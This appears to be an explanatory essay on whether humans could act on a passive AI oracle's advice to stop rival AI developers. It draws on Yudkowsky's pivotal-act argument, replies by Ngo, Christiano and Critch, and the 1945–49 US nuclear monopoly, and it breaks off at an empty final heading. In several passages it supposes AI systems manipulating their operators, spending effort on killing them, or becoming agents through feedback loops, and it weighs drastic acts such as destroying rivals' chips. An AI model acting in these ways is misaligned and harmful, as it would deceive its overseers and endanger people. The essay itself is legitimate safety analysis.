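# Human limits in acting on an AI oracle's advice to stop rival AI developers

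## Passive AI advisers and the steps from advice to action

An AI oracle is an artificial intelligence that answers questions, including requests for plans, and can act only through the people who read its answers. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, are interested in highly capable oracles. A government or company could ask one how to cure a disease, or how to stop a foreign laboratory from building a dangerous AI, and receive an excellent answer, but people would still have to act on it.

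An agent, by contrast, pursues goals by choosing actions, observing the results and choosing again. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how far goals direct its behaviour, and its "affordances", the range of things it can do. Their example of intelligence without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed. An oracle is close to that condition, except that people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even an AI in a sealed test environment has some influence over the world through its human operators.

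Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 for a similar design that he called tool AI. The discussion post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which starts with Google Maps. The software scores many possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can take or ignore. Karnofsky wrote that a tool differs from an agent in one line of the program. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed body of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Since the tool has no instruction to maximise anything, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anybody.

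He distinguished tools from oracles because the oracles he had read about had goals of their own. Other writers use "oracle" more broadly. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts both a tool without goals and an agent that can only answer questions as oracles. The difference matters a great deal for whether anyone should believe the answers, but much less for what people can do with them. Someone who doubts that an oracle could stop other developers can assume, for the sake of argument, that its answers are honest.

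Some researchers favour a powerful AI that only answers questions because agents with goals are hard to make safe. Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how to give an agent goals that reliably rule out harmful behaviour. Almost any goal also gives a capable agent some reason to resist shutdown and gather power, since both help it achieve the goal. A system without goals would have no such reasons and could still provide much of the benefit of AI. Scientists, for example, could still ask it their hardest questions. Bengio's proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain data and give probabilities for answers without pursuing goals. Karnofsky hoped that a tool would help so much in designing safe agents that earlier work on the problem would no longer matter.

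### The objection

If one developer chooses not to build AI agents, others still can. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to expect that somebody will. Customers want tasks done, and good advice is only a substitute for that. An AI that can act may also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. Bengio and colleagues also cite profit and military advantage as incentives. So the owners of a safe oracle will probably have rival developers, which are companies, states or other groups that could build a dangerous agent while the oracle's owners refrain.

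Karnofsky's answer to this was that if some programmers would launch an unsafe agent to gain power, the right response is security measures that stop them. That may well be correct, but people would still have to do the work, and they may not have long. In *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, that within two years of the first group being able to build an unsafe system of human-level generality, five more groups will be able to as well, including Facebook. Lead time is the period in which only the leading developer or developers can build the dangerous system. The two-year forecast could be badly wrong, but any finite lead poses the same problem. Yudkowsky concludes that someone must use the lead for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to prevent every other developer from building an AI that destroys the world.

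Critics of the oracle doubt that people could stop rival AI developers on its advice, even with a perfect plan. Governments and companies are slow, leak information, and disagree among themselves.

Their other complaint applies if people do manage to act on the advice. A group that keeps asking an oracle what to do, doing it and reporting the result is choosing actions and observing their results in a loop, as an agent does. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn a non-agentic AI into an agent by asking it how to reach some goal and continuously feeding back what followed from each action. They have bad actors in mind, but the loop has the same form when the goal is to stop a dangerous rival.

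Answering one of these complaints makes the other harder to answer. People who follow the plan promptly and exactly avoid the charge of slowness, but they also look most like extensions of the machine. Questioning every step keeps people in control but takes time.

### From advice to effect

Suppose a company owns a working oracle and its directors want to stop a rival abroad. At least nine steps separate their first question from any effect on the rival, and humans perform all of them.

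| Step | Who performs it | What can delay, expose or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Directors and the oracle's operators | They disagree about what they want, or ask the wrong question |
| Understand | Specialists who can follow the answer | The plan is very long, or rests on science that nobody has learned yet |
| Check | Engineers and outside experts | Tests take time, and every outside expert is one more person who knows |
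| Decide | Directors, ministers | Nobody wants to answer for a failure |
| Gain authority | Lawyers, officials, legislators, courts | The law forbids the plan, or one office withholds its approval |
| Recruit | Managers, commanders | Few people have the skills; some refuse and some talk |
| Act | Staff, diplomats, police, soldiers | Equipment fails, people make mistakes, the rival resists |
| Observe | Inspectors, analysts, spies | The rival hides its work, or the effects take months to appear |
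| Ask again | Operators and directors | Events have moved on, or the directors have lost their nerve or their jobs |

The oracle acts only between the steps of asking a question and understanding the answer. However fast it becomes, it can save only the time people would have spent working out a plan. Gwern makes this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this rule, the parts of a process that do not speed up limit how much faster the whole can become. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. Similarly, if planning takes three months of a fifteen-month operation, an oracle that plans instantly still leaves twelve months of work.

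How often people must consult the oracle also matters. *Superintelligence 15* notes that consulting an overseer once a day might be a small burden, while an overseer who had to understand every internal decision could make an AI very slow. An oracle is far better suited to a plan that needs one approval and then runs for a year than to one that needs a correction every hour.

People can save time by checking less, and Gwern expects them to. The more users trust a tool, the less they examine its answers before acting on them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Users also lose the skill of checking. Gwern again gives the example of drivers who follow a satnav. They become "appendages" of the software, and when enough of them follow it at once, they can change the traffic it was meant to predict. People can therefore shorten the checking as much as they like, but they then lose the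 human judgement that made the oracle seem safe.

They have less freedom with the steps in the middle of the table. The classic study of such steps is *Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, which follows a federal jobs project in Oakland, California. The US Economic Development Administration was to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a company that leased space there would expand and hire minority workers. The money was available, local people seemed to favour the project and there was little conflict, but several years later almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky put this down to the many approvals the project needed from many participants, and the need for agreements to hold once reached, rather than to a villain or a great blunder. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) retells the case.

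They also express the difficulty as a probability calculation. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *pⁿ*. With nine steps, that is 39 percent if *p* is 90 percent and 13 percent if *p* is 80 percent.

The calculation is weaker evidence than it seems. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities used in the model, and found that it fits only one special case of how organisations carry out policy. If it were generally true, the success of any federal programme would be a paradox, yet plenty succeed. One reason is that people try again after a refusal. If every step in the 80 percent chain gets a second attempt with the same odds, each step succeeds 96 percent of the time and the whole chain 69 percent. People can also bundle several approvals into one, or drop the part of the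 plan that causes the trouble.

This should give the oracle's owners some comfort, but second attempts use up lead time, and each new request tells more people what is going on. A public works project can survive both. However, nobody in Oakland thought that the world was at stake, and governments in an emergency can do in a week what normally takes them years. Oakland shows that goodwill and money do not guarantee action, but it cannot show how officials would behave if they believed that a rival was about to build something catastrophic.

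### What stopping a rival demands

Carrying out a plan against rival developers requires more than carrying out a plan to build a hangar. People have to act quickly, because all the steps, including any repeats, must fit within the lead time. They may need secrecy, since a rival that learns of the plan can speed up, hide its computers or move them to a friendlier country. They also need force, meaning any way to make a rival stop without its consent, such as a court order, a trade embargo, sabotage or an army.

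These demands conflict. An AI company has very little force of its own, so it must turn to a government, and then officials, lawyers and perhaps legislators learn of the plan. Each of them can slow it down or talk to a journalist. Telling fewer people protects the secret but excludes some whose skills or signatures the plan requires. Plans differ in how much they need each of the three. A treaty, for example, is public and relies mostly on consent, but it takes time to negotiate, and a state that does not want to sign can stay out.

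The objection implies two more demands that most plans do not face. The first is that the plan must stop every dangerous developer, because stopping four out of five may only change who builds the system. With five rivals and an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all five is 59 percent. A measure that cuts off something they all depend on would do better than five separate operations, provided that they do all depend on it. The measure would also have to work against groups that nobody has noticed.

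The other is permanence, or something near it. A developer that has lost its computers still has staff who remember their work. Other groups may enter the field later as the necessary methods and machines become easier to get. The oracle's owners must therefore keep the rivals stopped until there is a safe way to build such systems or a lasting arrangement not to build them. That could mean repeating the whole loop many times, through elections and changes of management. A small secret team, which may be the best choice for a quick strike, may be poorly suited to keeping watch for twenty years.

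### Knowledge limits and execution limits

A knowledge limit is an obstacle that exists because people do not know what to do, and good advice could remove it. An execution limit remains even when everyone knows what to do. For example, if a doctor correctly diagnoses a burst appendix at a small hospital with no surgeon, the diagnosis removes the knowledge limit, but the lack of a surgeon is an execution limit that a better diagnosis would not remove. For the owners of an oracle, execution limits include delay, leaks, lack of force and lack of will. Asking whether better advice would have removed an obstacle shows which kind of limit it is.

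An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots add little. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies this idea from economics to AI. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help with a task, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. His list of limiting factors includes the speed of the outside world, missing data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, physical law, and human constraints such as legislation and habit. Missing data doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between knowledge and execution, because getting the knowledge can itself require action. An oracle cannot say where a rival has hidden its computers if nobody has collected the evidence, and although it can say how to look, somebody else has to do the searching.

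The two kinds of limit also interact, because an oracle can take its users' weaknesses into account. Besides asking for a diagnosis, the doctor can ask what her hospital can do tonight with the staff it has, and the answer may be antibiotics and an ambulance to the city. A company could likewise ask for a plan that ten people can carry out, one that needs a single approval, or one that still works after a newspaper has printed it. Amodei expects a similar pattern in general, in which other factors limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but over time intelligence will make it possible to get around many of them, though never all.

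His optimism only partly applies to oracles. The AI he describes uses the internet, directs experiments and gives people instructions, and he thinks it would speed things up especially because it can act in the world. An oracle only gives advice, so nothing happens until its readers act on it. Getting around obstacles "over time" also doesn't help much if it takes five years and the lead over rivals is two.

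The test is also hard to apply fairly, because after any failure one can imagine advice good enough to have prevented it. Even a minister's lack of will can look like a knowledge limit if an oracle could have written a speech that would have changed the minister's mind. To be fair, the test has to consider only advice that the people involved could have understood, believed and used in the time they had. And the better a plan allows for human weakness, even supplying the words to persuade a reluctant official, the fewer decisions it leaves to anyone but the oracle.

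## The argument that a safe adviser is too weak to stop rival developers

Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that somebody must use the lead over rival developers for a pivotal act, and he doubts that a safe AI adviser could supply one. He gave his reasons in a 2021 online conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of 43 points about why advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.) Put together, the steps are roughly these:

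1. Once one group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, other groups will be able to do so within three months to two years.
2. Unless somebody stops them, one of those groups will build it and lose control of it.
3. The leaders cannot prevent this by refraining, because better chips and published methods keep bringing the same ability within reach of weaker groups.
4. Somebody must therefore use the lead to perform a pivotal act.
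5. People cannot perform one unaided, or they could do it today.
6. An AI that makes one possible must work out something that people could not.
7. An AI able to do that is too capable to be safe merely because it is weak.
8. People cannot make it safe by checking its plan first, because they cannot foresee everything that such a plan would do.

So an AI can be weak enough to be safe or strong enough to stop the rivals, but not both.

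Yudkowsky offered three months to two years as a best case, in which the few groups that have the system all decide not to make it powerful enough to destroy the world. In the 2022 list, the next group sometimes catches up after six months and sometimes after two years. This variation does not undermine the argument, since all these periods are short by the standards of governments. He also thinks that restraint by every powerful group would at most postpone the danger, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide.

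To show how much power a pivotal act requires, he uses a deliberately shocking example, "burn all GPUs", the chips that train most AI systems. He does not propose doing this, and he calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed. He uses it to test other people's ideas by asking anyone who suggests a safe system to explain how a system of that kind could be strong enough to shut down the world's GPUs. He does not disclose the act he has in mind because he thinks it would also be politically unacceptable. Readers therefore have only an overestimate and cannot judge how little power would be enough. If a much smaller act would do, a much weaker AI might be able to help with it.

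Yudkowsky argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that would stop every other developer, that people cannot already perform, and that an AI could make possible while still too weak to be dangerous. The rivals do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them, so an AI could help only by seeing something that neither side can. He says that having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter might be nice, but it would not stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later.

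The weakest step is the claim that people would already have acted if they could, which confuses ability with willingness. Many governments have the police and the legal powers to close every large data centre on their territory this year, but they don't, mainly because few officials believe they need to. A frightening accident could change officials' minds without superintelligent help, and Yudkowsky himself has since campaigned for an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI. But this flaw in the argument doesn't show that an oracle would help much, because everybody already knows how to switch off a data centre and the obstacle is a lack of will, which is an execution limit.

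### A dilemma for the oracle's owners

Ngo asked Yudkowsky to imagine a system that only writes plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily build a safe one, a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He asked what a better plan would contain, and why people able to follow it had not already thought of it.

An oracle's owners need it only if they can't stop rival developers unaided. In that case, its plan must include something beyond their own abilities, and they may be unable to check the plan or carry it out.

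Capable people may still need an oracle, because they may be too slow without one. Suppose that engineers could design a tamper-proof device that shows inspectors what a chip is doing, but would need five years. If the lead over rival developers were only two years, the design would come too late. An oracle that produced it in an afternoon would remove that delay, but factories would still have to make the device, and states would still have to agree to install it.

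Yudkowsky argues that people cannot fully check a very capable AI's plans, because the AI considers options that people never think of and its plans take effect in a world that nobody fully understands. If people can foresee everything a plan will do, he says, the AI that wrote it must be weaker than they are in that field. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study a perfectly accurate drawing and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they would not know the physics.

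However, they would not need the physics if they could build the machine and test it by holding a hand in front of it. People often rely on things they can test but not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. The difficulty for a thirteenth-century smith would be making a compressor and finding something to power it, and a better drawing would not help with either.

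Testing is also much harder when the plan is to stop rivals. Yudkowsky points out that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, because people will notice. Even a successful trial against one company would warn the others.

Much of his concern about checking is that the AI may be trying to deceive its readers. If the oracle is honest, its owners can ask what could go wrong, which assumptions are shakiest and what a hostile expert would say about the plan. This makes checking much easier than he allows, but the owners still have to ask the right questions. For example, owners who want to disable a rival's data centre may not think to ask which hospitals keep their records there.

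### What people could do once someone told them how

The dilemma overlooks acts that people cannot perform now but could if someone explained how. Yudkowsky himself gives the best example when he writes that if we got a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work reliably in practice, we could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. A textbook takes no actions and is very similar to a long answer from an oracle.

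He gives an example of such an idea from the history of machine learning. For decades, most neural networks passed their signals through a curved function called a sigmoid, which works badly when a network has many layers. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, the ReLU, does better. The ReLU, max(*x*, 0), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The idea took decades to catch on, but a programmer can write it in one line and test it in an afternoon.

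So people may fail to find an idea that they could easily check. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking a solution is much easier than producing one in virtually every field of research and development. He also argues that Yudkowsky is far too confident that people could not check an AI's proposals.

There are exceptions. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Proving that software will always work often takes programmers much longer than writing software that seems to work. A plan against rivals is harder to check than a formula because the result depends on how other people react, and a reader who lacks the expertise to devise a strategy may not know which parts to doubt. Christiano is probably right about most technical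 designs, but his argument gives much less assurance about a plan against rivals.

It is unclear whether any act of this kind would stop every rival. Yudkowsky says that people have looked for one and found nothing. Their failure is weak evidence about what an oracle would find, since an oracle is meant to find things that people miss, but it also gives no reason to think that such an act exists.

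He does accept that such an act is conceivable. He told Ngo that if aliens would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a computer-checkable proof of a hard mathematical conjecture, there would be a plausible route to safety through an AI that did nothing but prove theorems. A computer could check the proof, so people would not have to trust the AI, and they would not need an army because the aliens would supply the superintelligence. Without the aliens, people would have to find a way to use the theorem to stop a rival.

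The textbook has a similar gap. Its readers would use it to build a superintelligence, which would then presumably deal with the rivals. The oracle's owners would be getting around the limits of human action by building an agent. The pressure to automate in this way is one reason to doubt that people would stay in charge for long. Six months would also be too long if the lead were only three months.

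Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggests a less destructive pivotal act than melting GPUs. An AI would help people create fast-running simulations of human brains. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers would watch AI projects around the world and intervene before anything dangerous happened. An oracle could supply the science, but people would still need to scan the brains, build the computers and find some authority to intervene in other countries.

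An oracle could more plausibly help with smaller steps. For example, it might explain how to detect a large training run from outside the building, and inspectors could learn the method from a manual. This would not stop any developer by itself, but it would remove an obstacle to a treaty, because states hesitate to sign agreements that they cannot verify.

### Ngo's reply

Ngo questioned the link between an AI's usefulness and its danger. He thought people might build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. He argued that humans evolved in environments where they had to act constantly to survive. They also inherit very little knowledge through their genes, so each person must learn almost everything anew, which favours a general ability to pursue goals. An AI trained mainly to predict text or do mathematics develops under different conditions.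 GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, could already do some reasoning but showed little sign of having goals.

He expected training to leave out traits that brought no advantage, so an AI that mostly answers questions might never develop a long memory or much self-awareness. He imagined one that could run scientific experiments brilliantly for a few hours or days but would lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month. He also thought an AI might work out which plan would achieve a goal without choosing its words to achieve that goal, or might at least spend 99 percent of its effort on the problem and 1 percent on how to manipulate the people who would carry out the plan.

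Yudkowsky replied that skills do not separate so neatly. An AI that has only ever driven red cars will be very close to being able to drive blue ones. Finding a plan that works in the real world means searching for actions that lead to a particular outcome, and he thinks a powerful search of this kind is dangerous whatever system is built around it. He granted that a planner for hypothetical situations would be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it, but someone could get a plan for the real world just by describing that world to it as the hypothetical. He added that an AI that designs powerful technology while spending 1 percent of its thought on killing its operators would be lethal.

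Later progress has made one of Ngo's hopes look less likely by default. The evaluator METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the AI has a 50% chance of completing it. METR finds that time horizons are doubling every few months, and the best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can keep pursuing a goal. A cautious developer could also train a system without the skills that long tasks require. But rival developers evidently want their systems to have those skills and are succeeding.

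Even if Ngo is right that such a system would be safe, its owners still need a use for it. Yudkowsky remarked that a rock can be very safe but cannot save the world. Ngo mainly suggested using the system for research on how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky thought this was one of the most dangerous jobs to give an AI, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail.

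Ngo also mentioned monitoring every advanced AI project, and arguments strong enough to persuade world leaders to restrict development. Yudkowsky answered that states have never behaved in a way that would make thorough enough monitoring possible, and that the monitoring they would accept would not stop the knowledge from spreading. He also said that arguments that powerful would amount to superhuman manipulation. That conclusion seems hasty, because an oracle could help scientists design a clear demonstration of the danger that other scientists could repeat, and showing it to leaders would not require manipulating them.

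Neither pursued the point far. Ngo said that they probably disagreed about geopolitics as well, but he preferred to discuss how minds work, where he thought he had more to contribute. He also complained that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". Their conversation is therefore much more informative about whether a safe planner could exist than about what governments would do with its plans.

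### A campaign of eighteen months

METR's trend gives a rough idea of how much rivals' models could improve during a delay. Suppose that time horizons double every 3.6 months, and that the oracle's owners need eighteen months to stop their rivals. Time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. If the rivals' models could do eight-hour tasks at the start, their successors could do 256-hour tasks at the end, or more than six weeks of full-time human work. A plan designed around what rivals could do at the start might be badly out of date before the owners finished carrying it out.

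The campaign would take eighteen months, so it would fit within a two-year lead but not a three-month one. Time horizons would not quite double in three months, but would grow about a hundredfold in two years.

This calculation assumes that the trend continues, but it could speed up as AI does more AI research, or slow down if chips or money run short. A 32-fold increase in task length also does not mean a 32-fold increase in danger. Nobody knows at what time horizon, if any, an AI could destroy the world, and it might take one more doubling or ten to get there. The trend is also for leading models, and the rival that matters may be some way behind them.

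Most importantly for the oracle's owners, the calculation assumes that nothing slows the rivals until the last day. If an early measure instead halved their pace after six months, they would have 1.67 doublings in the first six months and another 1.67 in the remaining twelve, for a total increase of about tenfold. An imperfect measure can therefore accomplish a lot if it takes effect early.

The chance of stopping every rival also falls as the number of rivals grows. If the owners have an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each rival, their chance of stopping them all is 59 percent with five rivals and 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, with six. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all six, they would need about a 98.3 percent chance of stopping each one.

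Real attempts would not be independent. Stopping all six rivals would be more likely if they shared a supplier, and less likely if the first operation alerted the others. The calculation also gives every rival the same chance of escape, although a small start-up and a nuclear-armed state are hardly comparable. It leaves out second attempts, rivals that start again and groups nobody has noticed.

Finally, it counts stopping five of the six rivals as a failure. The chance that exactly one rival escapes is 35 percent, so the owners have an 89 percent chance of stopping at least five. Christiano and Yudkowsky differ mainly on whether stopping five is nearly as good as stopping all six or nearly worthless.

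### Christiano's reply

Christiano thinks it is a mistake to search for a single decisive act, because an AI that does what its owners want could reduce the danger in several ways at once. It could advance research on AI safety and produce convincing demonstrations of what unsafe AI might do. It could also use up the "free energy" (opportunities that nobody has yet taken) that a dangerous AI would need to grow explosively. The total effect could be large even if none of these is decisive.

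This suits an oracle quite well because research and demonstrations consist largely of knowledge, and people can test each result before they use the next. If one contribution fails, the others may still help. Christiano also expects AI to become useful for such work well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He argues that by the time AI can double the speed of AI research in general, it should also be able to speed up safety research a great deal.

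Yudkowsky's list already includes the answer that measures like these only delay a catastrophe. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent a year and that various partial measures cut it to 10 percent. Over three years, the total risk falls from 49 percent to 27 percent. Over ten years, it falls only from 89 percent to 65 percent. The numbers are invented, but any constant yearly risk accumulates in this way. Partial measures are therefore worth most if something more lasting follows soon, such as a reliable way to build safe AI.

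The value of modest improvements also depends on how likely catastrophe is without them. Christiano put the risk of losing control of the future to AI at around 20 percent, while Yudkowsky regards catastrophe as close to certain on the present course. Someone who thinks the world will probably survive anyway has good reason to welcome several modest improvements, but someone who expects disaster on almost every path may think they would only delay it.

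Some of the measures could backfire. A demonstration that AI is dangerous also shows that it is powerful, and a government that sees it may decide to build its own. An oracle that helps safety researchers might help their rivals more, if making AI stronger turns out to be easier than making it safe. Christiano's reply shows that an adviser can be valuable without providing a pivotal act, but not that enough modest contributions will arrive in time.

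Christiano also argues against the idea that an AI company should acquire overwhelming force to impose a limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. The same force would let the company dictate a new world order, and governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world in secret and how strongly governments would respond. He considers ordinary political influence more promising, though he is not optimistic about it. He agrees that preventing people from building powerful AI would take international coordination of a kind that has often failed, even when the stakes were clearer and the temptations weaker. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to such a challenge, but the COVID-19 pandemic made him less confident.

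### Critch's case against planning a forcible shutdown

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects to the planning itself. He argues that a laboratory that intends to destroy other companies' chips will frighten those companies. They may fear that it will do something drastic and end the world by mistake, so they will hurry to act first, perhaps with a pivotal act of their own. The laboratory would also have to hire people who are willing to violate property laws and national borders. Its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might leave with the AI on a memory stick to pursue a personal idea of the greater good.

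Critch still wants the world to change course, but through what he calls a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do part of the work. In his example, several states and companies make the internet far more secure and install equipment that can physically shut down computers running rogue AI agents. He admits that coordinating this would be very difficult, and claims only that it would be safer and more practical than having one institution do it all.

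Yudkowsky asked who would control this equipment, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank that such measures are frightening, and that a vague proposal can sound gentle because nobody has described the violence. His objection is a serious problem for Critch's example, because dividing the work among many states may make it more legitimate, but somebody still has to use force against those that will not cooperate.

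Bensinger answered that Critch had confused two meanings of "safer". When American regulators restricted COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from faulty tests, but the lack of tests did far more damage. Similarly, a laboratory that renounces pivotal acts becomes less likely to cause a disaster itself, but it may leave the world more exposed to one caused by somebody else. Bensinger also worried that every additional hurdle would slow the most careful developers. He estimated that, if the future is saved, there is only a 2 to 5 percent chance that a pivotal process will be how it happens. A critic of pivotal acts in the same discussion gave those acts about the same chance.

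Another participant thought that a laboratory's initial intentions would matter little, because a good AI would talk its owners out of a bad plan or into a good one. An honest oracle might well do that if its owners asked whether their plan was wise. But the harm Critch describes can begin before they ask anything, as soon as rivals suspect what the owners intend. A leaked question about how to disable a foreign company's computers, unlike one about how to verify a treaty, could start the race the owners feared.

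## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The Americans knew that Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, wanted atomic weapons too, but they did not stop him from getting them. This is one of the closest historical parallels to an AI developer with a lead over a dangerous rival.

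The US Department of Energy has since declassified the size of the stockpile. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces what American intelligence analysts predicted about the Soviet programme.

| Year | American bombs | CIA estimate of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | None yet |
| 1946 | 9 | Between 1950 and 1953 (October) |
| 1947 | 13 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 (December) |
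| 1948 | 50 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest (July) |
| 1949 | 170 | The same, five days before the Soviet test of 29 August |

Published counts differ. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives 6 bombs for 1945 and 235 for 1949. On either count the United States had a few dozen at most until 1948, and hardly anyone knew this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed atomic energy, complained that only a handful of officials could tell whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

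Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became more precise but less accurate. In July 1948 the CIA sent President Truman a memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as "remotely possible". This suggested that the American monopoly would last another five years, but it ended fourteen months later. On 3 September 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test, yet CIA analysts issued a paper on 20 September that still gave mid-1953 as the likely date (Burr 2009). Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

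The analysts' main mistake was to trust prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had very little usable uranium ore. From late 1946, an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making extremely pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The analysts calculated that this was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month, but they still believed the surveys and decided that the Soviets could not have that much ore. Soviet miners were already digging usable ore in the Urals.

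### The Baruch Plan

The American government first tried to stop its Soviet rival by agreement. In March 1946 a State Department committee, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own all uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant in the world. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the proposal, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment.

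Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and Baruch made it much tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Under the Baruch Plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the nuclear rules. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, but the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse, with countries destroying all atomic weapons within three months, keeping their vetoes, and punishing violations under their own laws. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

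Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the Baruch Plan for lessons about technologies such as AI. They conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed Soviet targets for American bombers. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because the Red Army was much larger than the Western forces in Europe, and they were confident of staying ahead in an arms race.

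These are mostly execution limits, since both governments understood the offer but wanted incompatible terms. Reconnaissance satellites might have eased the conflict over inspections, because they later let each side count the other's missiles without sending anyone in. An oracle could have explained them in 1946, but American engineers at Project RAND described a workable satellite that year, and the United States did not recover its first photographs from orbit until 1960.

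Zaidi and Dafoe also find the story partly encouraging. The United States seriously discussed giving up its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, which would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. Even hard-headed officials supported the idea, although many dropped it once it required a real concession. Policy was also rather haphazard. Truman chose Baruch largely to please Congress and conservatives, and soon regretted it.

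### The calls for war

Others wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Zaidi and Dafoe list several air force generals, including Curtis LeMay, who favoured force. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants destroyed by American atomic bombs. The political theorist James Burnham preferred to begin with subversion and bomb military targets if that failed. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack at once. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online essay and discussion, quotes him as saying he would ask "why not one o'clock?" if anyone suggested attacking at five o'clock that day.

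One listener remembered the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguing that America had to attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell instead proposed a conditional threat of war, which he hoped would prevent one. The distinction matters morally, but even a threat requires the will to act on it. If Stalin had refused the conditions, the Americans would have had to start the war or admit that they were bluffing.

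The idea also reached the White House. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a board of officers and scientists that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini. In December 1947 the board advised that the country must be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, marked this advice for Truman's attention and told him that the decision was political. Truman never adopted the policy.

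Public talk of preventive war grew mainly after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, called for a willingness to accept even "the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended an attack in an interview and lost his post. Time's *Background For War* reported that Americans kept discussing the subject even after Truman had quietened his officials. So the Soviet bomb helped create the will to act, but by then it was too late to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

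### Why the government declined

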